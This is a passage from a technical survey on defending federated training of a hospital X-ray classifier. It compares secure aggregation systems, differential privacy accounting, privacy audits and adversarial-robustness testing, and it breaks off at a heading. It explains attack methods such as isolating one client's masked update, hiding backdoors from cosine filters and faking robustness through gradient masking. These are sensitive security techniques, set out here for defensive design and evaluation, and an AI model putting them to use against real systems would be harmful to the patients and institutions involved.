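| RoFL | 1 | Server runs the checks honestly | Length or largest entry | Yes, but wrong masks force a restart | 502 s, 37 MB | 8,563 s |
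| EIFFeL | 1 | Server runs the checks honestly | Any public arithmetic test | Yes | 1,536 s, 12.5 GB | 19 s |
| ACORN | 1 | Server runs the checks honestly | Length or largest entry | Only ACORN-robust | 261 s, 0.3 MB | 5,091 s |
| RiseFL | 1 | Server runs the checks honestly | Approximate length, or similarity to a public vector | Yes, if most clients are honest | 9 s, 3.5 MB | 219 s |
| ELSA | 2 | Servers do not collude | Length | Yes | No comparable figure | No comparable figure |
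| ByzSFL | 2 | Servers do not collude | Similarity to a reference update | Yes, if a proof fails | 24 s, 37 MB (76,000 parameters, other hardware) | Not comparable |

The absolute times measured by Zhu and colleagues are pessimistic. *ACORN* (Bell, Gascón and colleagues, 2023) reports less than 80 seconds of computation per client for 250,000 entries, which is about an eighth of the time per entry that Zhu and colleagues measured. RoFL's published times are also about an eighth of theirs, so the ranking of these two systems seems reliable. The figures for EIFFeL are less certain, because its code was not public and Zhu and colleagues had to write their own version.

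RiseFL looks the most practical for the hospitals. With a million parameters and 100 clients, each round took 79 seconds on each client and 22 minutes on the server, while the other three systems ran out of memory. A hundred rounds would take a single server thread about a day and a half. A method such as SAFE-DSHB, with a round for each of 1,000 gradient steps, would take about two weeks.

### Was ByzSFL the first?

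Fan and colleagues call ByzSFL "the first system to achieve highly efficient Byzantine-Robust Secure Aggregation". EIFFeL, which they cite, already removed malformed updates that the server could not see, so they are wrong to write that no existing method achieves Byzantine robustness under secure aggregation. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues, 2026) lists several other schemes that combine privacy with robust aggregation. These include BREA and ByzSecAgg, which compute a rule similar to Krum on secret-shared updates, and ShieldFL, which applies cosine similarity to encrypted updates.

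The evidence also does not establish the narrower claim, which rests on the words "highly efficient". ByzSFL took 38 seconds per round for a network of 19,000 parameters on MNIST, compared with 3,224 seconds for a fully encrypted baseline that Fan and colleagues built. They also report that ByzSFL was faster than RoFL, but the times they give for RoFL, 131 and 122 seconds, are identical to those that Lycklama and colleagues had published from tests on different machines. Fan and colleagues did not time EIFFeL or RiseFL.

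ByzSFL also protects less than its description suggests, because the clients know the reference. An attacker can add to the reference a backdoor component of the same length at right angles to it, and the result still has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the reference. Fan and colleagues argue that a malicious update would have little similarity to the reference and so receive a very low weight, which is true of an arbitrary update but not of one built this way.

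### Checking the server's own work

EIFFeL and RiseFL protect updates from a malicious server, but they rely on that server to apply the test honestly, on the assumption that its operator wants a good model. A hospital that does not accept this assumption would want proof that the server neither dropped the hospital's update nor accepted a bad one.

Lesaignoux and colleagues provide such a proof in a protocol from September 2026. Each client publishes commitments to its update on a bulletin board that nobody can edit afterwards. The server adds up the updates, which the clients have scaled to the same length, and measures the cosine between each update and the sum. It then excludes updates whose cosine is below a threshold, averages the rest, and publishes proofs that it computed the similarities, exclusions and average correctly. Anyone can check these proofs without learning from them which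 clients the server excluded or how many.

The filter had to consist of operations that take little computation to prove, which rules out sorting and therefore the median. It still lost only 2.7 percentage points of accuracy on average across six attacks, three datasets and various shares of malicious clients, compared with 2.8 for the median and 4.1 for Krum. The best method lost 1.8 points but uses operations that are impractical to prove. Generating and checking the proofs took minutes at the scale tested.

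This protocol does not hide updates from the server. Lesaignoux and colleagues deliberately left that problem out because they considered it too much for one paper. Their protocol would suit hospitals that trust a public health agency with their updates but want to audit its decisions. If the hospitals want to hide their updates, they can still have each one tested individually with reasonable overhead. However, none of the systems compared here also lets them compare hidden updates with one another and verify that the server acted on the result.

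### Why a hidden sum is not differentially private

Secure aggregation hides who contributed what, but it reveals the exact sum. In the example with three clients, anyone who knows the 4 and the 7 can subtract them from 12 to learn the third number. Whatever cryptography is used, releasing the sum without noise violates differential privacy. Changing the 1 to a 2 changes the probability of the result 12 from one to zero, so no finite ε applies.

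*SRATTA* (2023) demonstrates a practical attack that recovers individual training records and sorts them by client, using only the combined models from federated averaging between a few organisations. The attack works only if the network's first layer is fully connected, which most image classifiers' first layers are not.

The remedy is distributed DP, in which each of the 45 honest hospitals adds noise with about 0.15 times the standard deviation that the sum needs. Unlike the masks, this noise does not cancel. Secure aggregation works with whole numbers, so the hospitals must use whole-number noise. Each hospital must also add more noise if some honest hospitals might drop out, to make up for the noise they would have added.

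Privacy noise makes it harder to check the length of an update. In the earlier example with ε = 1, 1,000 rounds and a million parameters, local DP added a noise vector about 30C long to a gradient of length at most C. Under secure aggregation, each hospital adds only a share of the noise, about 4.5C long, but an honest message can still be about 4.6C long. The server therefore has to raise its bound from C to at least 4.6C. A corrupted hospital can leave out the noise and send a malicious update as long as the new bound allows. Five of them could then move the average by 0.46C per round instead of 0.1C. The hospitals could commit to the gradient and the noise separately and prove the length of the gradient alone, but they would also have to prove that they drew the noise honestly. Otherwise an attacker could hide its malicious update in the noise.

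### How a malicious server can get round the masks

A server that breaks the protocol can isolate one client's update without breaking any encryption, for example by altering the model it sends to the other clients. In the small example, the server could send clients 1 and 2 a model in which the neurons of one layer never activate. Their gradients for that layer are then zero, so they send only their masks, 85 and 82. Client 3 receives a normal model and sends 34. The total is 201, or 1 modulo 100, which is client 3's number. The clients can detect this attack by comparing fingerprints of the models they receive.

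The server can also lie about who dropped out. If it has received 34 from client 3 but tells the others that this client disconnected, they help it recover the masks 55 and 12. It then computes 34 + 67 = 101 and again learns the 1. The standard protocol prevents this by giving each client a second, private mask. The other clients help remove either a client's private mask or the masks it shares with them, but never both. This works only if the honest clients agree on who has dropped out.

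A third method is to invent clients and subtract their updates from the sum. Phones are vulnerable to this if the server decides which devices are genuine, but 50 hospitals can guard against it by exchanging and verifying one another's keys before training begins.

Corrupted clients can create a similar vulnerability. To save time, RoFL lets clients start the next round while the server is still checking proofs from the last one, so clients may train on a model that an attacker has replaced with one designed to make their updates leak data. Lycklama and colleagues therefore have the server finish checking those proofs before it unmasks the new sum.

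The hospitals' noise shares still fully mask an update if the server alters the model. But if the server isolates one hospital's message by faking dropouts or inventing clients, only that hospital's share remains, which is about a seventh of the intended noise. By the formula behind the earlier example, this would raise ε from 1 to about 7.

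## Assembling a complete defence, from data intake to deployment

Each method described so far protects only part of the system, so the hospitals have to combine several. The order of the steps matters, because one step's guarantee can fail if another step comes before it.

### The central procedure

With a single trusted trainer, the hospitals could proceed as follows.

| Step | What the trainer does | Attack addressed | Trust assumed | Main cost |
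|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Rejects faulty files by fixed rules, groups images by patient and notes each image's hospital | Crude data poisoning | The trainer may see every record | Staff time, and some unusual but genuine images |
| 2. Public pretraining | Trains the network on public X-rays and chooses C, the step size and σₓ there | None directly, but less accuracy lost to privacy noise | The public images contain no poison | Computing time |
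| 3. Private training | Runs DP-CERT on the hospitals' records | Membership inference, reconstruction, small evasion attacks, a few poisoned records | The trainer adds the noise correctly | Lower accuracy, at least twice as many gradients |
| 4. Aggregation | Keeps one model, or trains one per hospital and lets them vote | Poisoning by whole hospitals, but only with a vote | The trainer knows where each record came from | With a vote, each model learns from only 10,000 records |
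| 5. Release | Publishes the model with its total ε, its δ and the unit they protect | Privacy attacks on the model | No unreported version leaves the building | Record-keeping |
| 6. Prediction | Takes a vote over noisy copies and gives outside users only the label | Evasion within the certified radius | Whoever runs the vote follows the procedure | About 10,000 runs per X-ray |
| 7. Monitoring | Limits queries and checks accuracy on newly labelled X-rays | Evasion by repeated queries | Staff may see the queries | Any retraining on the same patients adds to ε |

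Pretraining can greatly reduce the amount of private training needed. In *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) pretrained models for Google's phone keyboard, Gboard, on public web pages. One model then needed about 1,000 fewer rounds to reach the same accuracy with the same noise. The hospitals' threat model rules out pretrained networks from outside because they may contain backdoors. The hospitals can avoid this risk by pretraining their own network from random parameters, but the public images they use could still be poisoned.

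### The federated procedure

In federated training, the corrupted hospitals can skip any step that takes place on their own computers.

| Step | What happens | Attack addressed | Trust assumed | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intake | Hospitals verify one another's keys, agree on equal weights and filter their own records | Fake clients, inflated record counts, honest mistakes | Only honest hospitals apply the filter | Large hospitals lose influence |
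| 2. Public pretraining | The server trains a starting model, and the hospitals compare fingerprints of it | Different models for different hospitals | The public images contain no poison | Computing time |
| 3. Local training | Each hospital averages a patient's gradients over altered copies, clips the result and averages over patients | Evasion | Only honest hospitals do this | Extra gradients |
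| 4. Noise | A trusted server adds noise after aggregation; otherwise each hospital adds it before sending | Membership inference, gradient inversion | A trusted server, or none | Lower accuracy, especially without a trusted server |
| 5. Sending | Hospitals encrypt their updates or, for secure aggregation, round, prove and mask them | Eavesdropping, oversized updates | With masks, honest hospitals agree on who dropped out | Seconds to hours of proofs per round |
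| 6. Aggregation | The server applies a robust rule to readable updates, or adds up the hidden ones that pass the test | Model poisoning | At most five hospitals are corrupted | Some honest information |
| 7. Release and prediction | As in central training | Privacy attacks on the model, evasion | As in central training | As in central training |
| 8. Monitoring | The server tests every round's model on public X-rays and keeps earlier versions | Sudden collapse, false robustness | The server reports the results honestly | Time in every round |

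### Why the order matters

The hospital has to clip each patient's gradient before adding noise. Suppose a gradient is (100, 0) and the noise has a standard deviation of 4 in each coordinate. If the hospital adds the noise first and then shortens the result to length 1, it still points within a few degrees of the original direction. If the hospital clips first, the gradient becomes (1, 0), which is small enough for the noise to hide.

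When the server is curious, the hospitals must add noise to their updates before masking them, because secure aggregation gives the server the exact sum. Two of the Gboard models in the 2023 paper used secure aggregation, but the server added the noise after unmasking the sum. Their differential privacy guarantee therefore protects against people who see the model, but not against the server.

Rounding comes before masking too, and the privacy calculation has to allow for it. In the method of Xu and colleagues, each phone clips its update to length C, multiplies it by a scale s, rotates it randomly to spread its length over all coordinates, and rounds every number up or down at random. Rounding can lengthen the update, so they calculate the privacy loss from the larger bound

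√(C² + d/(4s²) + C/s + √d/(2s²)).

A phone repeats the rounding until its update fits this bound. With C = 1 and a million parameters, the bound is 1.12 at s = 1,000 and 1.001 at s = 10,000. For 50 hospitals, s = 10,000 would need about 15 bits per parameter, compared with 12 at s = 1,000, before any allowance for noise.

A proof of length, as in RoFL, has to cover the exact numbers that the hospital then masks, including the noise.

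The hospitals also have to count every earlier use of patients' records. If they train ten versions with ε = 1 each and release the best, a safe total is ε = 10. Xu and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover "modest" tuning. They also found that the best step size and clipping bound hardly differed between languages, which supports choosing these settings on public data.

Data filtering can add to the privacy loss in the same way. A fixed rule applied to each record separately adds none, because removing one patient doesn't affect which others remain. But if a hospital keeps only its 9,000 most typical images, removing one of them lets another in. Two records then change instead of one, and ε can double. If a network trained on all the records flags suspicious labels, removing one record may change which of the others it flags, and many could change at once. The hospitals could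 train this network privately with ε = 0.2, filter the records with it and train the classifier with ε = 0.8, for a total of 1.

### Adversarial training with many clients

Most federated defences cover only training and do nothing about altered inputs afterwards. The obvious remedy is federated adversarial training, in which each client runs PGD on its own images, trains on the resulting adversarial examples and sends its update as usual.

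Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2020) made the first attempt at federated adversarial training in *FAT*. They divided standard datasets evenly among 51 clients, which all took part in every round and altered half the images in each batch. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy was 35.6%, compared with 38.6% in centralised training. The gap was wider on Fashion-MNIST, at 69.4% against 80.4%.

Training became unstable on a more realistic collection of handwriting from 3,500 people, and failed to converge when clients altered half or all of their images from the start. Altering 10% of the images for 200 rounds and 80% afterwards gave a robust accuracy of 33.7%, but accuracy on clean images was only 72.3%, ten points lower than in central adversarial training. A stronger attack, with more steps and random restarts, reduced the robust accuracy of every model on this dataset by a further 10–20%.

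Differences between clients cause much of the difficulty in federated adversarial training. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (2021) found that these differences reduced both clean and robust accuracy much more in adversarial than in ordinary training, and suggested that the clients' models drift further apart between rounds. *Delving into the Adversarial Robustness of Federated Learning* (2023) explains that a client with unbalanced data also produces unbalanced adversarial examples. A hospital with few diseased patients, for example, would train its model mostly to resist changes to healthy X-rays. *Combating Exacerbated Heterogeneity for Robust Models in Federated Learning* (2023) also attributes the loss of robustness to adversarial training increasing the differences between clients. These larger differences make it harder for a robust aggregation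 rule to distinguish corrupted hospitals' updates from honest ones.

### How corrupted clients create false robustness

Zizzo and colleagues also tested attacks on federated adversarial training using MNIST digits. They used the largest number of corrupted clients that each aggregation rule should tolerate, which was 24 of 51 for the trimmed mean and Krum. Against the trimmed mean, the attackers sent updates 1.5 standard deviations from the honest average. Clean accuracy fell only from 99.0% to 94.0%, but robust accuracy fell from 92.8% to 46.2%. A server that checked only clean accuracy would have missed most of the damage. The test was extreme because, with 24 attackers, the server averaged only three values per parameter, whereas it would average 40 with five attackers among 50 hospitals.

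Against Krum, which uses a single client's update, the attackers submitted a model that only looked robust. They trained it with its output scores divided by 100, then removed the division. This made the scores so large that the probabilities were almost exactly 0 or 1 and the loss barely changed when the image did, which is a form of gradient masking. The model's measured robust accuracy was 82.0%, but it fell to 0.3% under an attack that scaled the scores back down.

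In *Certified Federated Adversarial Training*, Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues (2021) proposed a check for models with false robustness. After each round, the server computes an upper bound on the loss that any small change to a set of held-out images could cause. On MNIST, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the average bound was 0.15 for an honestly trained model and about 8,500 for a falsely robust one. The server rejects the round if this bound has changed by more than 10% or if any measure of accuracy has fallen by more than a tenth.

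The server tests the combined model, so this check would also work with secure aggregation. An attacker who knows the test images could try to make the model pass on those images alone, but on CIFAR-10 this attempt did not produce a working model. The 10% limit may be too strict for private training, because noise also changes the model from round to round. A single corrupted hospital could also make the server reject every round unless the server can identify and exclude that hospital.

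### Transferable attacks and the missing combination

In August 2026, Xiong and colleagues tested federated adversarial training against transferable attacks. Each client had a personalised model, and the attacker used its own model to prepare images that would fool the others, with r = 8/255. Their defence combines adversarial training with a filter that splits each image into components and learns how much weight to give each one. The table shows accuracy on the attacked CIFAR-10 images for two networks and four attacks.

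| Training | Clients with similar data | Clients with differing data |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | Below 1% | Below 1% |
| Federated adversarial training | 78–84% | 45–49% |
| With the added filter | 80–85% | 50–57% |

The filter helps, but accuracy is still about 30 percentage points lower when the data differ. The results for similar data look better than the RobustBench record of 73.71% for changes of the same size, because transferred attacks are easier to resist than attacks aimed directly at the victim's parameters. The figures would therefore overstate how well 50 hospitals sharing one model are protected.

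Xiong and colleagues used plain averaging and did not study privacy. The other tests of federated adversarial training described here did not use differential privacy either. A non-exhaustive search found no method that combines federated adversarial training with both differential privacy and robust aggregation.

Training fewer parameters might make it easier to combine robustness with privacy, because the norm of the privacy noise grows with √d, where d is the number of trained parameters. In *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, Li, Angelov and colleagues (2024) kept a pre-trained network fixed and had five clients train 7.4 million added parameters on clean and attacked images. On real photographs, the detection error was 26.3% without an attack and 29.0% with one. But they used plain averaging without differential privacy, and tested the model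 only on the kinds of attack used in training.

### What deployed systems do

Google's keyboard is the best-documented large deployment of federated learning with DP. Its privacy guarantees are user-level, with each phone counted as one user. The method, DP-FTRL, adds noise to the running total of updates and limits how often each phone takes part. It does not require phones to be selected at random, which Google could not ensure because phones join only when charging and on a suitable network.

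| Report | Models | Guarantee (δ = 10⁻¹⁰) |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Seven models that rank candidate words | ε from 5.13 to 9.56 |
| 2024 | More than 30 language models | ε from 0.994 to 13.69 |
| 2026 | An English model trained in protected hardware | ε of about 4.7 |

An ε below 1 required a very large population. *Advances in private training for production on-device language models* (Xu and Zhang, 2024) reports that the Brazilian Portuguese model used more than 12,000 phones per round and let each phone join at most twice in 2,000 rounds. Fifty hospitals are too few to hide a whole hospital's contribution this way. An ε of 13.69 exceeds the limit of 10 that the same article calls reasonable.

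Xu and Zhang (2025), in *Synthetic and federated*, state that DP now covers all Gboard production language models trained on user data. They describe a system with a trusted server. They also pretrained models on conversations written by a large language model. Before any private training, these models predicted the next word 22.8% more accurately, in relative terms, than models pretrained on web text.

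*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that requires less trust in Google. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it to trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that the server's operator cannot read. A key service running in the same kind of hardware releases decryption keys only to programs listed in a public log. Outsiders can inspect these programs to check that they add the noise.

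The new system also needs less noise for the same privacy. It collects all the data before training starts, so it can space out each phone's contributions evenly. Daly and colleagues measure privacy loss with ρ, which converts to ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). For the English model, ρ fell from 0.641 to 0.215, so ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7. Training took three weeks instead of two months. In a live test with 3.5 million phones in each group, users' typing speed and correction rate stayed about the same.

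None of these publications describes a defence against poisoned typing data or altered inputs. Clipping gives some incidental protection, because in a round with 6,500 phones, one phone can move the average by at most C/6,500. The 2026 system also stops model poisoning by phones, because they upload data instead of gradients. But it relies on AMD and Intel processors whose protection has known weaknesses. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a way to reduce this dependence by running secure aggregation inside the protected hardware, although that system computes statistics and does not train models.

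### A design with a trusted server

Suppose a public health agency runs the server and the hospitals trust it. They could pretrain a network with a million parameters on public X-rays and then train all its parameters for 1,000 rounds. In each round, every hospital computes gradients for all its patients' X-rays and one noisy copy of each, averages the gradients for each patient and clips each patient's average. It adds up the clipped averages, divides the sum by a fixed 10,000 and sends the result over an encrypted connection. The agency takes the trimmed mean of the 50 updates, adds noise and updates the model. Each hospital uses randomised smoothing when it makes predictions.

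The trimmed mean suits this design because one patient has little effect on it. Removing a patient changes one hospital's update by at most C/10,000, and the trimmed mean by at most a fortieth of that. With ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷, the noise vector would be about 0.9C long. Under local DP, the formula used earlier gives each hospital a noise vector about 36C long, which averaging reduces to about 5C. SMEA would need more noise than the trimmed mean, because one patient could change which group of hospitals it selects.

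The main drawback is computation, since each hospital computes about 20 million gradients in total. The design protects patients' privacy from the other hospitals and outside users, limits what five corrupted hospitals can do to the model, and certifies predictions against small changes to an X-ray. No published experiment has tested this exact combination, so its accuracy is unknown.

An intruder at the agency could still read every hospital's update, and corrupted hospitals could still slowly plant a backdoor with a trigger too large for the certificate to cover. The design also does not hide facts about a hospital as a whole.

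### A design with a curious server

If the server is curious, each hospital has to add noise to its own updates, and training a million parameters would require too much of it. The hospitals could instead pretrain the network on public X-rays, keep most of it fixed and train only about 10,000 parameters on their patients' records, which would cut the length of each noise vector to about a tenth. They could also do the adversarial training during pretraining, where it adds nothing to ε and no corrupted hospital can interfere. They would need to test whether the resulting robustness carries over to their own patients.

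There are two ways to send the updates. The figures below assume 10,000 trained parameters, 1,000 rounds, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁷.

| Method | Noise in the average | How far five corrupted hospitals can move the average per round |
|---|---|---|
| Local DP with a robust rule | 0.5C | About 0.03C by hiding in the noise, plus whatever differences in data allow |
| Shared noise, secure aggregation and proofs of length | 0.08C | 0.11C in any direction |

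SAFE-DSHB, which uses local DP, is the better choice for this threat model, with CAF as the robust rule. It needs about seven times as much noise, but the noise largely cancels over many rounds, unlike the attackers' influence. Momentum reduces the norm of each hospital's noise from 3.6C to about 0.25C, which leaves little noise to conceal malicious updates. Each hospital's privacy guarantee depends only on its own noise, so it still holds if other hospitals omit theirs or the server breaks the protocol.

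This design has its own weaknesses. The server can learn facts about each hospital, such as roughly how common the disease is there. Secure aggregation would hide these facts better. ByzULDP would not solve the problem, because it needs a trusted server and far more than 50 clients. A backdoor in the public images could survive in the fixed part of the network, and the network may miss signs of disease that its fixed features do not capture. Corrupted hospitals could still plant a backdoor slowly, as in the trusted design.

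If the hospitals trusted a processor's manufacturer more than the server's operator, they could run the central procedure in protected hardware, as Google does. Corrupted hospitals could then poison only their own records, and the trainer would need much less noise than under local DP. But Daly and colleagues had trained only models of up to 10 million parameters this way, and they expect much larger models to need graphics processors in the protected hardware.

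## Testing a joint defence

No published experiment shows how well either of the hospitals' two designs works, so the hospitals have to test the one they choose. A sensible order for the tests is as follows.

1. Write down the threat model with numbers: here f = 5, ε = 1 for each patient, a value of r for altered X-rays, and what the server and the hospitals can see. Decide in advance which results would rule the design out.
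2. Check the privacy accounting and the code that adds the noise.
3. Attack privacy, the finished classifier and the training process separately. Use adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with full knowledge of the defence.
4. Let the attackers work together.
5. Run the same tests on strong alternatives.
6. Report all the results for the same trained model.

The hospitals can rehearse all of this on public X-rays divided among 50 simulated clients, so that failed attempts cost their patients no privacy.

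### Checking the code

A tester should first use separate software to recompute ε from the noise level, the number of steps and the way the trainer draws batches. The recomputed ε is valid only if the training code does what the calculation assumes. Tools exist for finding code that does not. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) examined 12 open-source libraries for differential privacy and found 13 violations.

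Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ by one record. It makes every noise step in the second run return the same output as in the first. If the program still takes a different path, private data have leaked into a part that should not depend on them. The tool also measures how much the input to each noise step changes. Suppose a program counts records, doubles the count and adds enough noise to hide a change of 1. With three records the doubled count is 6, and with four it is 8, so the tool reports a change of 2 instead of the declared 1.

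The real errors were similarly simple. One library clipped outliers but computed its statistics from the unclipped data. Another ran two noisy calculations on the same column and counted the privacy loss of only one. Cebere and colleagues stopped at the first error in each implementation, so there may be more. A test that finds no errors covers only the pairs of datasets the tester tried.

### Auditing ε with an attack

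A privacy audit uses membership inference to check a claimed ε. Under differential privacy, an attack's true-positive rate (TPR) and false-positive rate (FPR) must satisfy TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ. Rearranging this gives

ε ≥ ln((TPR − δ)/FPR).

If an attack detects 2% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3.0, so a claim of ε = 1 is false. Auditors allow for chance by reporting a lower bound on ε at, for example, 95% confidence.

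An audit gives only a lower bound on ε, so it can disprove a privacy claim but not confirm it. How close the bound comes to the true value depends largely on what the auditor can see and control. Auditors usually plant canaries, artificial or unusual records added to the training data at random. *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) designed canaries to be easy to detect, but its audit without access to the training process gave an average lower bound of only 0.39 for a network trained from scratch with ε = 8. According to *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (2026), audits can come within about 30% of the proved value when the attacker has more power, such as complete control of a canary's gradient.

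Agrawal, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Ask Gauss*, obtained a close bound from a single training run. Their auditor sees the noisy gradient at every step and measures how far it points in each canary's direction. The canary's score is the sum of these values over all T steps, divided by √T. With C = 1, the scores average zero for absent canaries and q√T for present ones. In the main experiment, q was 0.0819 and T was 2,500, so the average for present canaries was about 4.1, and the standard deviation was about 2.6 in both groups. The auditor fits a Gaussian to each group's scores and calculates the smallest ε consistent with the difference between them.

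They then planted three errors in a program with a stated ε of 8. The table compares their lower bounds on ε with those from two earlier one-run audits, by Steinke and others (2023) and Mahloujifar and others (2025).

| Program | True ε | Steinke and others | Mahloujifar and others | Agrawal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.0 | 3.3 | 4.7 | 6.7 |
| Noise set for half the real clipping bound | 22.0 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 15.8 |
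| Twice as many steps as planned | 12.1 | 4.3 | 6.7 | 9.8 |
| Twice the stated sampling rate | 18.9 | 5.5 | 9.4 | 16.2 |

The new audit detected all three errors, because each bound was above the claimed value of 8. The oldest audit detected none of them, and its result of 5.5 would have seemed to support the claim even though the true value was 22.

The hospitals could run this audit during their real training, because it uses only noisy gradients, which the privacy guarantee already covers. The bounds changed little above 1,000 canaries, which would be 0.2% of the hospitals' collection. However, the Gaussian formula assumes the trainer adds up the gradients. A trimmed mean might discard a canary's contribution, so the hospitals would first have to check that the formula still applies.

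Ready-made tools can do the statistics, but testers should check what the output means. For example, one method in *PrivacyGuard* (2025) reports the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. This is a cautious estimate of the leakage, but it does not prove that a claimed ε is false.

### Attacking the most exposed records

Many privacy defences have no differential privacy guarantee (ε), only evidence that known attacks did badly against them. Song and Mittal (2020), in *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, retested two defences whose designers had reported membership inference accuracies of 50% to 52%, close to guessing. Simple threshold attacks were right 59% to 74% of the time. One of the defences protected members of the training set no better than early stopping did.

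*Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading*, by Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), shows that better statistics can also hide a serious leak. Suppose the hospitals published only whether one named patient was in the training set. This "name and shame" defence gives that patient no privacy. But an attacker would detect only one of 500,000 members, or 0.0002%, and adding more patients would lower that percentage, making the defence look even better.

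Ordinary training has a milder version of this problem. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA detected about 4% of all members of a CIFAR-10 training set, but the detection rate for the most exposed image was 99.9%. Measuring the rate for a single image took 20,000 models, because it can only be estimated from many training runs.

Canaries reduce the computation needed for the test. Aerni and colleagues trained 64 models and added each of 500 canaries to a random half of them. This gave 16,000 cases in which a canary was absent, enough to measure a false-positive rate of 0.1%. Wrongly labelled images made good canaries for ordinary training because a model can only learn their labels by memorising them. The 500 most exposed genuine images would have worked less well, with an average detection rate of 63%.

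The canaries and the attack must both suit the defence. HAMP replaces a model's probabilities with random ones in the same order, which makes LiRA unreliable, so Aerni and colleagues instead checked which of 18 shifted or mirrored copies of an image the model classified correctly. Self-supervised learning first learns features from images without labels, so mislabelled images are useless as canaries. For this defence, the researchers used images from a different dataset as canaries and attacked the features directly.

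The table shows the share of members detected at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, first with standard LiRA on ordinary images and then with adapted attacks on canaries.

| Defence | Standard test | Adapted test | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMP (random probabilities) | 2.1% | 28.5% | 88.0% |
| RelaxLoss (keeps the training loss from falling too low) | 2.2% | 74.1% | 88.6% |
| Self-supervised learning (MoCo version) | 2.0% | 65.0% | 88.4% |
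| DFKD (trains the final model on synthetic images) | 1.3% | 72.2% | 91.8% |
| SELENA (imitates models that never saw the record) | 6.8% | 52.7% | 92.9% |
| DP-SGD, medium accuracy | 0.7% | 2.7% | 88.3% |
| DP-SGD, high accuracy | 2.2% | 9.5% | 91.1% |
| DP-SGD, very high accuracy | 4.8% | 63.2% | 91.8% |
| None | 13.4% | 100% | 94.1% |

The five defences without a guarantee leaked roughly ten times as much as the standard test suggested. DFKD, which ranked safest of the five on that test, was actually the second worst.

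At accuracies up to 91%, carefully tuned DP-SGD was much better than any of the five. But it used so little noise that its formal privacy guarantee was meaningless, with an ε above 3,000 for the medium version and above 100 million for the high one. Designers usually compare their methods with an older, less accurate form of DP-SGD, which makes the new methods look more useful than they are.

This advantage does not extend to the highest accuracies. At 91.8% accuracy, DP-SGD leaked almost as much as DFKD. SELENA's apparent lead over DP-SGD at that level reflects the design of the test. The attack on SELENA works when the training data also contain a near-copy of the canary, and they did only half the time. When the copy was always present, the attack detected 99.7% of members.

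The DP-SGD results come from attacks on the finished model, but a corrupted hospital sees the model in every round. Even so, a detection rate of 9.5% implies an ε of at least 4.6 before allowing for chance, so this version could not replace the hospitals' guarantee of ε = 1.

### Attacking the finished classifier

Gradient masking can make tests with altered images overstate robustness, as Boenisch and colleagues saw in private networks. One cause is extreme confidence. In a network with two labels, if the raw score for the correct label is 110 higher than the score for the wrong one, the wrong label has a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁸. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds this to zero, which makes the gradient zero too. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) found such zero gradients in networks trained on images from paper ballots, and made the attack work again by changing its loss function.

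AutoAttack, the set of four attacks used for the RobustBench figures, reduces the risk of choosing a weak attack. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. If a model classified every unattacked image correctly and each attack fooled it on a different 10% of them, its robust accuracy would be 60%, compared with 90% under any one attack alone.

A fixed set of attacks cannot adapt to an unusual defence. In diffusion purification, the defender adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it, hoping to remove the attacker's changes as well. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that one such defence, DiffPure, had a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10 when its designers tested it with AutoAttack.

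The random noise gives the attacker a different gradient on each run. Attackers usually respond with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many runs of the defence. With 20 independent runs, the random part of the average shrinks to about 22% of its size in a single run. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) found that PGD with EOT fooled purified classifiers more often than AutoAttack did. If a step such as rounding has no usable gradient, the attacker can substitute a similar smooth function when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).

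*DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) found that averaging over all random runs can also fail, because it can give the attacker a poor direction. It instead concentrated on the runs that were easiest to fool.

*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) traced much of the apparent robustness of purification to two mistakes by testers, who had used inaccurate gradients and purified each attacked image only once. A real attacker can submit the same image repeatedly. If the defence fails 10% of the time, an attacker who makes ten independent attempts has a 65% chance of succeeding at least once.

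The DiffBreak software also includes an attack that makes smooth, large-scale changes that are hard to notice. *TARO* (2026) reports that this attack reduced the robust accuracy of a version of DiffPure to 0.0%. This figure can't be compared directly with 70.64%, because the attack limits how different the image looks rather than how much each pixel changes. *TARO* also presents a new purification method that withstood the attack much better, but its designers ran that test themselves.

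Experience suggests waiting for independent tests before trusting a defence. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that researchers broke ten detectors of adversarial images in one study, seven of nine defences from a 2018 conference in another, and 13 later defences in a third. Attackers may soon need less expertise. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) asked AI agents to break 51 published defence implementations. The best agent succeeded on 21%, and an updated version reports 37% for a group of agents. Newer models will probably do better.

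The hospitals' classifier is also random, because it takes a vote over noisy copies. A tester should attack the whole vote, average the gradients over the noise and include an attack that doesn't use gradients. The certificate also helps to check the code. If an attack changes the answer within the certified radius for clearly more than 0.1% of images, the accepted risk of error, the program has a bug.

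The tests should include crude changes such as blurring and cropping, which the certificate may not cover. *Auto-ART* (2026), a literature review, cites a comparison of 16 models under nine attacks at 20 strengths. When the attacker could choose the most damaging combination, the models did worse than random guessing.

### Attacking the training process

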